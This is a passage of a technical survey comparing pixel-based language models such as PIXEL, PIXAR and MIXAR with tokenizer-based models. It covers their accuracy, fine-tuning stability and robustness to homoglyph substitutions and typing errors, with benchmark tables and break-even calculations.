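Xing and colleagues report that image input matches text input, with scores of 37.8 and 37.3 respectively. But the text model in that comparison had no extra training, and the image model's gain of 15.6 points on film reviews offsets its loss of 9.4 on MMLU. When both versions trained on the same 145,000 examples, text led by an average of 3.7 points. Images let more training examples fit in the same memory, which helps when computing power is limited.

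In translation into English, the model with image input did better on average than a text model trained on the same data. Its score on COMET, a measure of translation quality, was higher for Russian (71.4 vs. 65.3) but lower for German (65.6 vs. 67.9).

Xing and colleagues also altered characters, replacing letters in MMLU questions at probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, following one of the 2019 VIPER attacks. Their examples are mostly accented letters, so the test provides little evidence about exact homoglyphs. Without training on altered text, the model lost markedly less accuracy with images than with text at every level, though the paper shows the losses only in a graph.

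The graph plots the drop in accuracy, and the image model started more than nine points lower. Since guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, the image model had about 27 points to lose and the text model about 37, which could explain some of the difference in the drops. The tiny font may also have helped the image model, because an accent at that size covers very few pixels. If the model ignores accents because it can barely detect them, it may also have trouble distinguishing pairs such as "schon" and "schön".

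Larger models can save tokens by reading text as images, without special training. In *Text or Pixels?*, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find a number hidden in a long passage. When the passage was an image, the models found the number 97% to 99% of the time and used 38% to 58% fewer tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers packed more text into the same image. Summaries of news articles were slightly worse when the models read the articles as images, and GPT-4.1-mini's score for matching words fell from 23.8 to 22.0.

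The savings did not always make the models faster. Qwen took 22% to 34% less time with images, but GPT-4.1-mini took two to three times as long. Li and colleagues did not test altered characters.

### Why accuracy falls with images

If a defender switches a vision-language model from text to images, how much performance it loses depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven such models on both kinds of input. The table shows results for three of them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the last column, the model first transcribed the image and then answered from its own transcript.

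| Model | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, image | GSM8K, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4 | 71.0 | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.8 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |

GPT-5.2 scored almost as well when questions arrived as images, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost two thirds of its mathematics score. Misreading explains little of Qwen's drop, since it solved the problems once it had transcribed them. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and found that models given images often skipped the step-by-step working and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter.

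Transcribing the image first is the same method as the 2021 OCR defense, but with a newer system reading the text. It substantially improved the scores of the two small models tested here but lowered GPT-5.2's by 28 points. In another approach, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on images of questions paired with each model's own worked answers to the text versions. This raised both models' accuracy on images to at least the level of their accuracy on text.

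The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points. Handwriting lowered it the most, while ordinary printed fonts caused few problems. Xing and colleagues similarly found that switching their model from Noto Sans to Georgia, a serif font, changed its MMLU score by only 0.2 points, whereas PIXEL had been much more sensitive to serifs. The image encoder in a vision-language model was trained on text in many typefaces, so it may also tolerate imperfect homoglyphs better. Sun and colleagues did not alter any characters, so their results can't confirm this.

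### Training an image encoder on many fonts

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning*, trained an image encoder, Pixel Linguist II, to represent the meaning of rendered text. They rendered text in varying sizes, using 393 font files and more than 5,000 background textures, and also trained on millions of ordinary captioned pictures. The encoder learned to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings, and to pictures and their captions.

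In small trial runs, Yuan and colleagues measured how well the encoder found the right document page for a query, on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 37.8 with the full mixture, 31.0 when all the text was the same size, and 1.7 with one text size, plain backgrounds and no ordinary pictures. They attribute much of the drop to 1.7 to shortcuts, where the encoder matches superficial features of the image instead of reading the text. Because they removed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the lack of visual variety. The result still suggests a risk for models like PIXEL and Yang and colleagues' system, which learned from a single font.

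With 80% of its visual tokens removed, Pixel Linguist II still found documents better than CLIP, an older image encoder, did with all of its tokens. This reduction is relative to other image inputs, not to text tokens. The main comparisons are also with other image encoders, so they don't show how much accuracy a text model would lose by switching to image input.

Yuan and colleagues did not test homoglyphs or other altered characters. Training an encoder on each letter in hundreds of fonts should make it less sensitive to small differences in shape, which could help it treat a Cyrillic к as a k. But training on several scripts could also make this harder, as with PIXEL-M4.

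## MIXAR, a model that reads and writes pixels, 2026

PIXAR, which researchers in Edinburgh introduced in 2024, was the first language model to read text as pixels and write its answer as pixels too, patch by patch. PIXEL can't write text, and Yang and colleagues' model receives images but writes ordinary tokens. PIXAR's multilingual successor, MIXAR, followed in 2026. The researchers tested both PIXAR and MIXAR on text with look-alike characters.

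### PIXAR and the blurred next letter

PIXAR draws text as a strip 8 pixels high, with each pixel either black or white. A 12-layer Transformer processes the strip from left to right and predicts the next two 8×8 patches, which hold about three characters. To write more, the program adds the prediction to the strip and runs the model again. PIXAR was trained on the same English books and Wikipedia articles as PIXEL.

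For each pixel j in the next patches, the model gives a probability pⱼ that the pixel is black. Training minimizes

L = −Σ [xⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

where xⱼ is 1 if the true pixel is black and 0 if it is white. The program then blackens every pixel whose probability is above 0.5.

Like PIXEL, MIXAR draws a blend of the possible letters when it is uncertain which comes next, because the best pⱼ is the chance that the next letter has ink at pixel j. Suppose that I, L and T are equally likely and each is drawn on a 3×3 grid.

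| | I | L | T | Chance of ink | Pixels drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 010 | 100 | 111 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅓ | 110 |
| Row 2 | 010 | 100 | 010 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 010 |
| Row 3 | 010 | 111 | 010 | ⅓, 1, ⅓ | 010 |

The result is none of the three letters and looks more like a 1. A model that writes tokens avoids this because it has to pick one letter.

After this training, only 54.8% of PIXAR's outputs on LAMBADA, a test where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, began with an English word that OCR software could read. The researchers therefore added a second, adversarial stage of just 200 steps. A copy of the model, called the discriminator, learned to distinguish real patches from generated ones, given the text before them, while PIXAR learned to generate patches that the discriminator would mistake for real ones. A mixture of several letters is easy to recognize as fake, so PIXAR had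 to generate a single letter instead.

*PIXAR* reports that readability rose to 82.2%. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 5.7% to 13.8%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-2. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about who is in which room, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 19.6%, compared with 26.8% for GPT-2.

### Eight languages and larger patches

MIXAR keeps PIXAR's design but uses 32×32-pixel patches, because many Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters are illegible at a height of 8 pixels. The smaller version has 116 million parameters in 12 layers, and the larger has 477 million in 24. Pretraining the larger version took about 20 days on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

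The pretraining text came from web pages in English, German, Spanish, Italian, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It filled 138 billion patches, the same number as PIXAR's, but only 12.6% were English. None of the eight languages is written in the Cyrillic or Greek alphabets, which supply many of the best look-alikes for English letters.

Larger patches seem to reduce accuracy slightly in English. In short trial runs with models of about 475 million parameters, the average GLUE score was 73.2 with 8×8 patches and 72.0 with 32×32.

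To compare MIXAR fairly with a model that uses ordinary tokens, the researchers also trained MGPT-2, a tokenizer-based model the size of GPT-2, on the same web text. When sorting sentences by topic in the eight languages, MGPT-2 averaged 77.8, the smaller MIXAR 67.1 and the larger one 78.5. The smaller MIXAR did badly mainly in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which *MIXAR* attributes to fine strokes being lost even at 32×32. But the larger model received the same images and closed the gap, so the cause was probably the smaller model's size.

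### Practice on its own output

An earlier version of MIXAR had an adversarial stage like PIXAR's. It was so unstable that the researchers needed 44 runs to find one that did not make the model worse. The current version uses reinforcement learning instead. Starting from a random word boundary, the model writes a group of 8 or 16 short continuations, and a program gives each one a reward:

r = d · σ(D) + (1 − d) · (0.7 · tile + 0.3 · pix)

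D is a discriminator's score for how real the patches look, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. "Tile" is the share of small sections of the image that match the true text exactly, "pix" is the share of matching pixels, and d sets the balance between realism and correctness. Training makes the better continuations in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

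In the adversarial stage, the model always received the true preceding text, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains it to do so. The table shows the effect on a version of MIXAR with 8×8 patches.

| Second stage | LAMBADA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.4 | 15.6 |

The paper is less clear about what helped the models with 32×32 patches. Its list of settings gives the discriminator at least half of the reward, but another passage says that every reward that included a discriminator made these models worse.

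### Scoring a picture of an answer

MIXAR's answer is an image, so scoring it requires converting it to text first. PIXAR's developers used two OCR programs and accepted an answer if either recognized the right word. The current version of MIXAR uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a vision-language model, as an OCR judge.

The scoring program first draws the correct answer and compares it with MIXAR's output. If the pixels match exactly, the answer counts as correct and the judge isn't needed. Exact matches make up about a quarter of the larger model's correct answers. If the pixels don't match, the program enlarges MIXAR's image fourfold, places it on a white square and sends it to the judge to transcribe.

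The judge can raise MIXAR's score by turning bad letters into the right word, although the researchers argue that its errors can only lower the score. When the researchers gave the judge the whole bAbI prompt in their own trials, it worked out some answers from the question, and the weaker first-stage models scored higher than the second-stage ones. They now give it only the generated part on bAbI. On LAMBADA, it still gets some of the preceding passage, which helps the program find where the answer begins but also gives the judge some context to guess from.

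On bAbI, an answer also counts as correct if the right word is among the first three words the judge transcribes. GPT-2 writes text directly, so the judge's errors can raise or lower only the pixel models' scores.

The renderer cuts off the tails of letters, so q and g produce identical pixels, as do 0 and o. The scoring treats each pair as the same character. This is a drawback of the same-image argument, since a model that can't distinguish a look-alike from the original also can't distinguish two ordinary characters that its renderer draws alike.

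### Accuracy on clean text

PIXAR appears only in the earlier version's tests, which used the older OCR programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English from both versions.

| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA, earlier | bAbI, earlier | LAMBADA, current | bAbI, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.6 | 41.4 |
| MGPT-2 | 124M | 18.8 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
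| PIXAR | 113M | 13.8 | 19.6 | not tested | not tested |
| MIXAR, smaller | 116M | 8.0 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| MIXAR, larger | 477M | 12.6 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 34.6 |

GPT-2's LAMBADA score nearly doubled between the versions although the model is the same, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

The MIXAR model the same size as PIXAR did worse in English, presumably because the same number of training patches also had to cover seven other languages. Working in pixels greatly reduced accuracy compared with MGPT-2, which was trained on the same text. The smaller MIXAR got about a third as many LAMBADA answers right as MGPT-2, and the larger one got about half as many with nearly four times the parameters.

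### The attack on PIXAR and the earlier MIXAR

In all these tests, each letter of the prompt had a set chance of being replaced with a random look-alike from the Unicode confusables table. The researchers used only look-alikes that the models' fonts can draw. None of the models had trained on altered text.

PIXAR was fragile. Replacing 1% of the letters cut its LAMBADA accuracy from 13.8% to 9.1%, while GPT-2's fell from 17.1% to 15.0%. PIXAR outperformed GPT-2 only when the replacement rate reached 10% on LAMBADA and 20% on bAbI, and at those rates both models scored below 5%.

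The earlier version of MIXAR held up better. The table shows the percentage of its clean accuracy that each model kept.

| Model | Patch size | LAMBADA, 1% altered | LAMBADA, 10% altered | bAbI, 1% altered | bAbI, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 88 | 14 | 81 | 23 |
| PIXAR | 8×8 | 66 | 32 | 58 | 24 |
| MIXAR, smaller | 32×32 | 103 | 56 | 90 | 62 |
| MIXAR, larger | 32×32 | 91 | 47 | 96 | 60 |

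Larger patches may be part of the reason. A letter 8 pixels high has very few pixels, so a slightly different shape changes a large share of them. But MIXAR's training data also included accented letters from German, French and other languages, which could have made some of the substitutes more familiar. An attack on the 8×8 version of MIXAR would help separate the two explanations, but the tests cover only the 32×32 models.

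### The attack on the current MIXAR

The next two tables give accuracy in the current tests, with the share of clean accuracy in brackets. LAMBADA comes first.

| Letters altered | GPT-2 | MGPT-2 | MIXAR, smaller | MIXAR, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 1% | 30.0 (92%) | 24.6 (94%) | 9.0 (98%) | 12.6 (94%) |
| 5% | 19.0 (58%) | 15.6 (60%) | 8.8 (96%) | 13.2 (99%) |
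| 10% | 8.4 (26%) | 7.2 (27%) | 7.6 (83%) | 9.6 (72%) |
| 20% | 1.6 (5%) | 2.2 (8%) | 4.8 (52%) | 7.4 (55%) |
| 30% | 1.0 (3%) | 1.0 (4%) | 4.0 (43%) | 4.4 (33%) |
| 40% | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 3.4 (37%) | 2.6 (19%) |
| 50% | 0.0 (0%) | 0.2 (1%) | 1.8 (20%) | 1.8 (13%) |

These are the results on bAbI:

| Letters altered | GPT-2 | MGPT-2 | MIXAR, smaller | MIXAR, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
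| 1% | 43.2 (104%) | 36.2 (95%) | 17.0 (102%) | 34.6 (100%) |
| 5% | 35.8 (86%) | 24.2 (64%) | 15.0 (90%) | 23.8 (69%) |
| 10% | 23.0 (56%) | 14.0 (37%) | 13.2 (80%) | 18.6 (54%) |
| 20% | 8.0 (19%) | 4.2 (11%) | 11.2 (67%) | 11.4 (33%) |
| 30% | 1.0 (2%) | 2.0 (5%) | 8.4 (51%) | 8.0 (23%) |
| 40% | 0.0 (0%) | 0.8 (2%) | 6.4 (39%) | 3.6 (10%) |
| 50% | 0.0 (0%) | 0.2 (1%) | 4.4 (27%) | 2.2 (6%) |

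With 10% of letters altered, the MIXAR models kept 54–83% of their clean accuracy, compared with 26–56% for the models with tokenizers. The ranges overlap because GPT-2 kept slightly more of its accuracy on bAbI than the larger MIXAR model did.

All the scores are multiples of 0.2, so each test probably had 500 questions. If so, the larger MIXAR's lead over GPT-2 on LAMBADA at 10% (9.6 against 8.4) is six questions and could easily be due to chance. Its LAMBADA leads at 20% and above are less likely to be.

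### A large share of a small score

The share of accuracy a model keeps under attack measures its sensitivity to the attack, but a user cares more about how many answers are right. At a 5% attack rate, the smaller MIXAR kept 96% of its LAMBADA accuracy and GPT-2 kept 58%, yet GPT-2 still gave more than twice as many correct answers. On bAbI, GPT-2 gave more correct answers than either MIXAR at every rate up to 10%.

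The smaller MIXAR's shares on bAbI mean even less, because it scored only 16.6% on clean text. The sample questions mention six places, so naming one at random would be right about 17% of the time. The model may do more than guess, since some of its wrong answers are probably unreadable, but at this level it has little understanding to lose. The larger MIXAR clearly beat guessing on clean text, with 34.6%, but fell to 18.6% when a tenth of the letters changed.

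Above 20%, the smaller MIXAR also gave more correct bAbI answers than the larger one. Increasing the model's size greatly improved its clean accuracy, but these results don't show that it improved robustness.

Which model is better depends on how much of the incoming text has been altered. Suppose a share a of the LAMBADA passages has 20% of its letters altered and the rest are clean. GPT-2 then scores 32.6(1 − a) + 1.6a, and the larger MIXAR scores 13.4(1 − a) + 7.4a, so MIXAR does better only if more than about 77% of the passages are altered. On bAbI, the same calculation gives a threshold of two thirds. A spam filter might reasonably give more weight to the altered messages, since those are the ones someone is trying to get past it, but even then MIXAR's score of 7.4% on altered passages would be of little use.

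### Why a nearly unchanged picture still causes errors

Exact homoglyphs can't affect MIXAR's output, so its entire loss must come from look-alikes that change the image. Many pairs in the confusables table differ in MIXAR's main font, Pixeloid Sans. That font also covers only 174 of 304 Cyrillic characters and one of 96 Armenian characters. Fallback fonts supply most of the rest, so an altered word may mix letters from two typefaces.

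People barely notice such a mixture, but MIXAR was trained on a single set of fonts, with Pixeloid Sans for nearly all its English text. The researchers also tested it on bAbI questions in two unseen fonts. They give no scores, but say the new patches were very difficult for the model and compare changing the font to attacking every letter. Training on many typefaces, as Yuan and colleagues did with their image encoder, might help, but nobody has tried it with MIXAR.

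A substitute character of a different width also shifts the text after it, as in PIXEL's continuous rendering. This shift alone probably does limited harm, because common words appeared in many positions during MIXAR's training.

On these tasks, a single error can also make the whole answer wrong, whereas a classifier can often miss a word and still assign the right label. In many of the LAMBADA examples that the researchers show, the missing word appears earlier in the passage, so the model can copy it. With 10% of letters altered, a seven-letter word such as "hallway" has a 52% chance of containing at least one look-alike. MIXAR then has to recognize the word, choose it over the alternatives and draw it legibly, and it gets no credit if it fails at any of these steps.

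Copying could also make the comparison with GPT-2 unfair. If GPT-2 copies "hаllway" with its Cyrillic а, the answer looks right to a person but doesn't match the correct string, and the scoring may well reject it. The judge will probably transcribe the same shapes from MIXAR as ordinary letters. The paper doesn't discuss such cases, so it is unclear whether they contributed to GPT-2's sharp drop in performance.

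### Characters the fonts can't draw

The attack is limited to characters that the fonts can draw, so gaps in the fonts don't affect the results, but a real attacker could use other characters. MIXAR's renderer never uses fonts installed on the computer it runs on. This keeps the images identical on every machine but leaves some characters without an image. The renderer reports these characters instead of silently replacing them, and a developer would have to decide how to handle them.

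If the system skips an unsupported look-alike for the "a" in "bank", the model receives "bnk", although a reader whose computer has the right font still sees "bank". Drawing an empty box instead damages the word in a similar way. Rejecting the whole message would stop the attack but also block some harmless text with rare symbols. A byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's can at least represent every character, so the test leaves out a failure that only the pixel model has.

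The tests also leave out accent marks added as separate characters, invisible characters and optimized attacks. The researchers show examples of altered text in the other Latin-alphabet languages but report attack scores only for English. They also did not try repairing GPT-2's input with a lookup table. As in PIXEL's confusables test, that repair would probably have undone most of the damage, and GPT-2's accuracy on unaltered LAMBADA text was more than twice that of the larger MIXAR.

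## The cost of adapting PIXEL to a task, 2026

MIXAR has to generate its answers as images, and many of its errors are unrelated to attacks. PIXEL looks better suited to a spam or toxicity filter because it only has to output a label. But a developer has to fine-tune it first, and Tang and colleagues found in October 2026 that PIXEL is much harder to fine-tune than BERT.

Both models were fine-tuned on SST-2, a film-review test where guessing scores about 50%, and on MNLI, where guessing scores about 33%. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

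### Runs that fail to train

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's values after each small batch of labeled examples. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. The new classifier starts with random values, and the examples come in random order. A number called the seed determines both.

Tang and colleagues tried six learning rates on 24,000 MNLI examples, with the same ten seeds at each rate. They counted a run as successful if, in the tenth epoch, it got more than half of its training examples right and its loss (the error that training reduces) was below 1. The table shows accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over all ten runs at each rate, including the failures.

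| Learning rate | BERT runs that trained | BERT accuracy | PIXEL runs that trained | PIXEL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 | 67.9 | 0 | 35.6 |
| 0.000005 | 10 | 75.4 | 8 | 54.5 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 76.0 | 8 | 59.6 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 77.0 | 8 | 61.5 |
| 0.00004 | 10 | 77.0 | 9 | 61.4 |
| 0.00005 | 10 | 77.1 | 0 | 36.4 |

BERT trained successfully in all 60 runs and PIXEL in 33. Raising the learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 reduced PIXEL's successful runs from nine to zero but made almost no difference to BERT.

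PIXEL probably failed for different reasons at the highest and lowest learning rates. A model that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.099. At the highest rate, half of PIXEL's runs ended within 0.001 of that value, so they had learned essentially nothing. At the lowest rate, all ten runs ended slightly below it. BERT also learned most slowly at that rate, so PIXEL may have needed more time.

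Repeating a run with the same seed did not always give the same result. Two runs that had failed at 0.00001 trained when the researchers repeated them. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny differences this causes may determine whether PIXEL trains. Another run, at 0.00003, reached 58% accuracy and then fell back to guessing.

The researchers also tried a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Extending it from 100 adjustments to 400 cut the successes from eight to six at a learning rate of 0.00001 and left them at eight at 0.00003. Larger batches might work better, but Tang and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 throughout this comparison. Larger batches usually prevented failures in the 2021 translation models, and Chai, Liu and colleagues found in *Autoregressive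 Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024) that they made fine-tuning more stable for a pixel model that predicts the next patch.

A developer can also repeat a failed run. If eight runs in ten succeed and the outcomes are independent, two attempts will both fail only 4% of the time. Once the developer has found a suitable learning rate, failures therefore mainly add training runs rather than prevent PIXEL's use. Published scores can leave out failed runs. For example, *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* averages the best three runs for each result.

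### More passes and more labeled examples

PIXEL also started learning later. At a learning rate of 0.00003, every BERT run met the success criterion in its first epoch, while PIXEL's successful runs took four to eight.

In a separate MNLI comparison, Tang and colleagues gave each model its own, longer training schedule. PIXEL could train for up to 80 epochs, stopping early if 12 passed without improvement. Seven of the ten PIXEL runs trained successfully, reaching their best accuracy at a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT on the same seeds. In one recorded run, PIXEL's accuracy stayed between 33% and 38% for ten epochs, then climbed to 55.7% at epoch 15 and 62.2% at epoch 25. BERT reached 76.2% by epoch 2.

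PIXEL used a batch size of 128 and BERT used 32, so PIXEL's 21 epochs took about 3,900 weight adjustments and BERT's 3 epochs took about 2,250. PIXEL therefore made less than twice as many adjustments, but the amount of computation depends mainly on how many examples go through the model, and that number was seven times higher for PIXEL.

The early-stopping rule may have stopped some PIXEL runs that would have succeeded. Two of the three failed runs had their best score at epoch 3, so the rule would have ended them around epoch 15, when the recorded run had only recently begun to improve. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already noticed in *Improving Language Understanding from Screenshots* that models trained on pictures of text are sensitive to the number of adjustments in a way that BERT is not.

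To isolate the effect of the amount of labeled data, Tang and colleagues adjusted the model 15,000 times in every run and changed only the number of different examples. Runs with smaller sets repeated each example more often. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Task | Labeled examples | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2,000 | 89.9 | 65.9 |
| SST-2 | 8,000 | 91.9 | 77.9 |
| SST-2 | 24,000 | 92.5 | 80.4 |
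| MNLI | 8,000 | 73.4 | 59.4 |
| MNLI | 24,000 | 77.2 | 65.6 |

BERT trained on 2,000 film-review sentences did better than PIXEL trained on 24,000. By the end of every run, the model got more than 99.5% of its training examples right, so PIXEL could memorize even the smallest set but needed many more examples to do well on new sentences.

PIXEL's score of 80.4% averages two runs at about 86% and one at 69%. With seven more seeds, eight of the ten runs scored between 85.7% and 88.0%, and two scored about 68%. All ten labeled at least 99.8% of the training sentences correctly, so a developer who looked only at training accuracy would miss this kind of failure. Detecting it requires setting aside some of the labeled examples.

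The gap between the models narrows with far more data. When Rust and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL on all 393,000 MNLI examples, it came within six points of BERT's 84.0. For *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining*, Kesen and colleagues retrained PIXEL on newer English web text, and it reached 83.2, averaged over its best three runs. But few developers of a spam filter will have hundreds of thousands of labeled messages, and they may need new examples for new scams.

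### Why PIXEL needs so much adaptation

Tang and colleagues next tested how useful each model was before fine-tuning. They froze the pretrained model and trained only a simple classifier on SST-2. For comparison, they also trained each model from random values, without pretraining.

| Training on 24,000 SST-2 sentences | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, no pretraining | 78.8 | 54.0 |
| Classifier only, pretrained model frozen | 86.1 | 66.7 |
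| Whole pretrained model | 92.3 | 85.9 |

Frozen BERT scored 6.2 points lower than fully fine-tuned BERT, while frozen PIXEL scored 19.2 points lower than fully fine-tuned PIXEL. Even BERT without pretraining beat frozen PIXEL. BERT probably did better here because its tokenizer identifies words from the start. If "awful" is always the same token, a model can learn to link it to bad reviews from a few thousand labeled sentences. PIXEL first has to learn to recognize the word in an image.

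These results come from one seed, and the two models used different training settings. The classifier also computed only a weighted sum of the entries in the sentence's average vector, so PIXEL may contain useful information in a form that such a classifier can't use.

*Pixology*, a 2024 study by Tatariya and colleagues, looked for this information inside the model by training small classifiers, called probes, on the output of each of PIXEL's 12 layers. Each probe predicted one property of a sentence, such as its length, which of 1,000 words it contains, or the tense of its main verb. The study probed BERT in the same way, along with ViT-MAE, an image model with the same design as PIXEL but no training on text.

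In the lowest layers, PIXEL did about as well as ViT-MAE, which suggests that these layers mostly contain visual information. Its accuracy at identifying the words in a sentence rose until layer 7, while BERT's was highest near the input. On questions about grammar, PIXEL peaked at layer 9, later than BERT. On the hardest questions about meaning, both models peaked between layers 9 and 12, but PIXEL scored much lower. It came close to BERT on tense and on singular or plural, where visible endings such as "-ed" and "-s" reveal much of the answer.

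Part of the problem may be PIXEL's continuous rendering, which produces different patches for the same word depending on where it appears. PIXEL seems to use several layers to identify these patches as the same word, which leaves fewer layers for grammar and meaning.

If so, starting each word at a new patch should help. A small model with that layout did about as well on the probes as full-size PIXEL, which has four times as many parameters. A small model with PIXEL's original layout did no better than ViT-MAE.

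The bigram layout complicates this explanation. It also gives a word the same patches every time, yet the bigram model did worse than PIXEL on the probes. After fine-tuning, it did better than PIXEL on both the probes and the tasks. A frozen model's probe scores therefore don't reliably predict how well it will do after fine-tuning. Tatariya and colleagues also warn that a probe can find information the model never uses, or can itself learn the answer from its training examples.

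More layers help to some extent. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining*, results on sentence length and word identity stopped improving by layer 3 or 4 in models with 12 layers, while they kept improving until layer 9 in a model with 24. The larger model did better on grammar, but it too used many of its early layers for visual processing.

Training PIXEL on another language task first made later training much more likely to succeed. Tang and colleagues took two seeds that had failed on MNLI and ran each five times from each of three starting points. Training succeeded in one of the ten runs that started from the original PIXEL, and in all ten that started from a PIXEL already trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. It succeeded in nine of the ten that started from a PIXEL trained to sort Bible verses by topic, even though that earlier training used only 860 examples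 and the model did not do very well at the task.

The runs that trained successfully reached about 64% to 65% accuracy with or without practice, so practice made success more likely but didn't improve the final model. The experiment used seeds already known to fail, so it doesn't measure the usual failure rate. It suggests a remedy that takes developers little extra work. It also supports the view that much of the difficulty comes from the pretrained model, since the researchers carried over only the encoder and discarded the practice classifier.

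### Robustness to typing errors

Tang and colleagues then tested the successfully fine-tuned models on text with typing errors, but not on homoglyphs. The errors came from MulTypo, a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It replaces a letter with one from a neighboring key, adds a letter, drops a letter or swaps two consecutive letters that a typist would type with different hands. It does not change numbers. On average, English readers found 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 sentences with the same kinds of changes made without regard to the keyboard.

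The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words, so at 40% a ten-word sentence has four errors, or roughly one for every 12 letters. Both models had trained only on clean text. The table includes RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT.

| Error rate | BERT, SST-2 | PIXEL, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | PIXEL, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
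| 0% | 92.3 | 85.5 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 83.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 85.2 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 60.9 | 81.2 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 67.2 |

At the 40% rate, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 7.2% on MNLI, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%. PIXEL's clean scores were closer to chance, so it had less accuracy to lose. It still lost a smaller share of its accuracy above chance, about 8% on SST-2 and 15% on MNLI, compared with 44% and 42% for BERT.

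Typing errors also made BERT's input longer and slower to process, because its tokenizer splits misspelled words into more pieces. At the 40% rate, BERT's inputs grew by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%. A swap barely changes the image's length, and an added letter takes up only about half a patch, which a dropped letter elsewhere can offset.

Tang and colleagues think this stable input partly explains PIXEL's robustness, along with the model's ability to recognize slightly altered words. Word splitting can't fully explain BERT's losses, however, because RoBERTa also uses a subword tokenizer and lost only 8% of its clean accuracy on SST-2. RoBERTa scored higher than PIXEL at every error rate on both tasks, so a developer worried about typing errors would do better to switch to RoBERTa than to PIXEL.

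Exact homoglyphs could change this ranking because, unlike typing errors, they don't alter PIXEL's input image. The effect of accents and imperfect look-alikes is harder to predict from these results.

### How much of the text must contain errors

As with GPT-2 and MIXAR, the choice between BERT and PIXEL depends on how much of the text is noisy. Suppose that a share q of the inputs is noisy. Let B₀ and P₀ be the clean accuracies of BERT and PIXEL, and B₁ and P₁ their accuracies on noisy text. Their overall accuracies are

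BERT = (1 − q)B₀ + qB₁

PIXEL = (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁

The two are equal when PIXEL's loss on the clean inputs matches its gain on the noisy ones, so that (1 − q)(B₀ − P₀) = q(P₁ − B₁). Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q = (B₀ − P₀) / ((B₀ − P₀) + (P₁ − B₁))

PIXEL does better overall when the share of noisy text is above this value. The formula applies only if BERT is better on clean text and PIXEL is better on noisy text.

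On SST-2 at the 40% error rate, BERT leads PIXEL by 92.3 − 85.5 = 6.8 points on clean text, and PIXEL leads BERT by 82.6 − 73.5 = 9.1 points on noisy text. Their average scores are equal when 6.8 / (6.8 + 9.1), or about 43%, of the inputs are noisy, and PIXEL's is higher above that share. At error rates of 20% and below, BERT also leads on noisy text, so it scores higher on any mix of clean and noisy inputs.

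On MNLI, BERT scored higher than PIXEL at every noise rate tested. Noise reduced PIXEL's accuracy far less than BERT's, but PIXEL was 14 points behind on clean text. Even at 40% noise, PIXEL scored 57.8 and BERT 58.1, so BERT would do slightly better even if every input were noisy.

The calculation assumes that each input is either clean or has errors at the full 40% rate, and that every mistake costs the same. If a mistake on a noisy input costs c times as much, the formula becomes

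q = (B₀ − P₀) / ((B₀ − P₀) + c(P₁ − B₁))

With c = 5, the SST-2 threshold falls from 43% to 13%. MNLI still has no threshold, because PIXEL has no lead on noisy text and so gains nothing from the extra weight.

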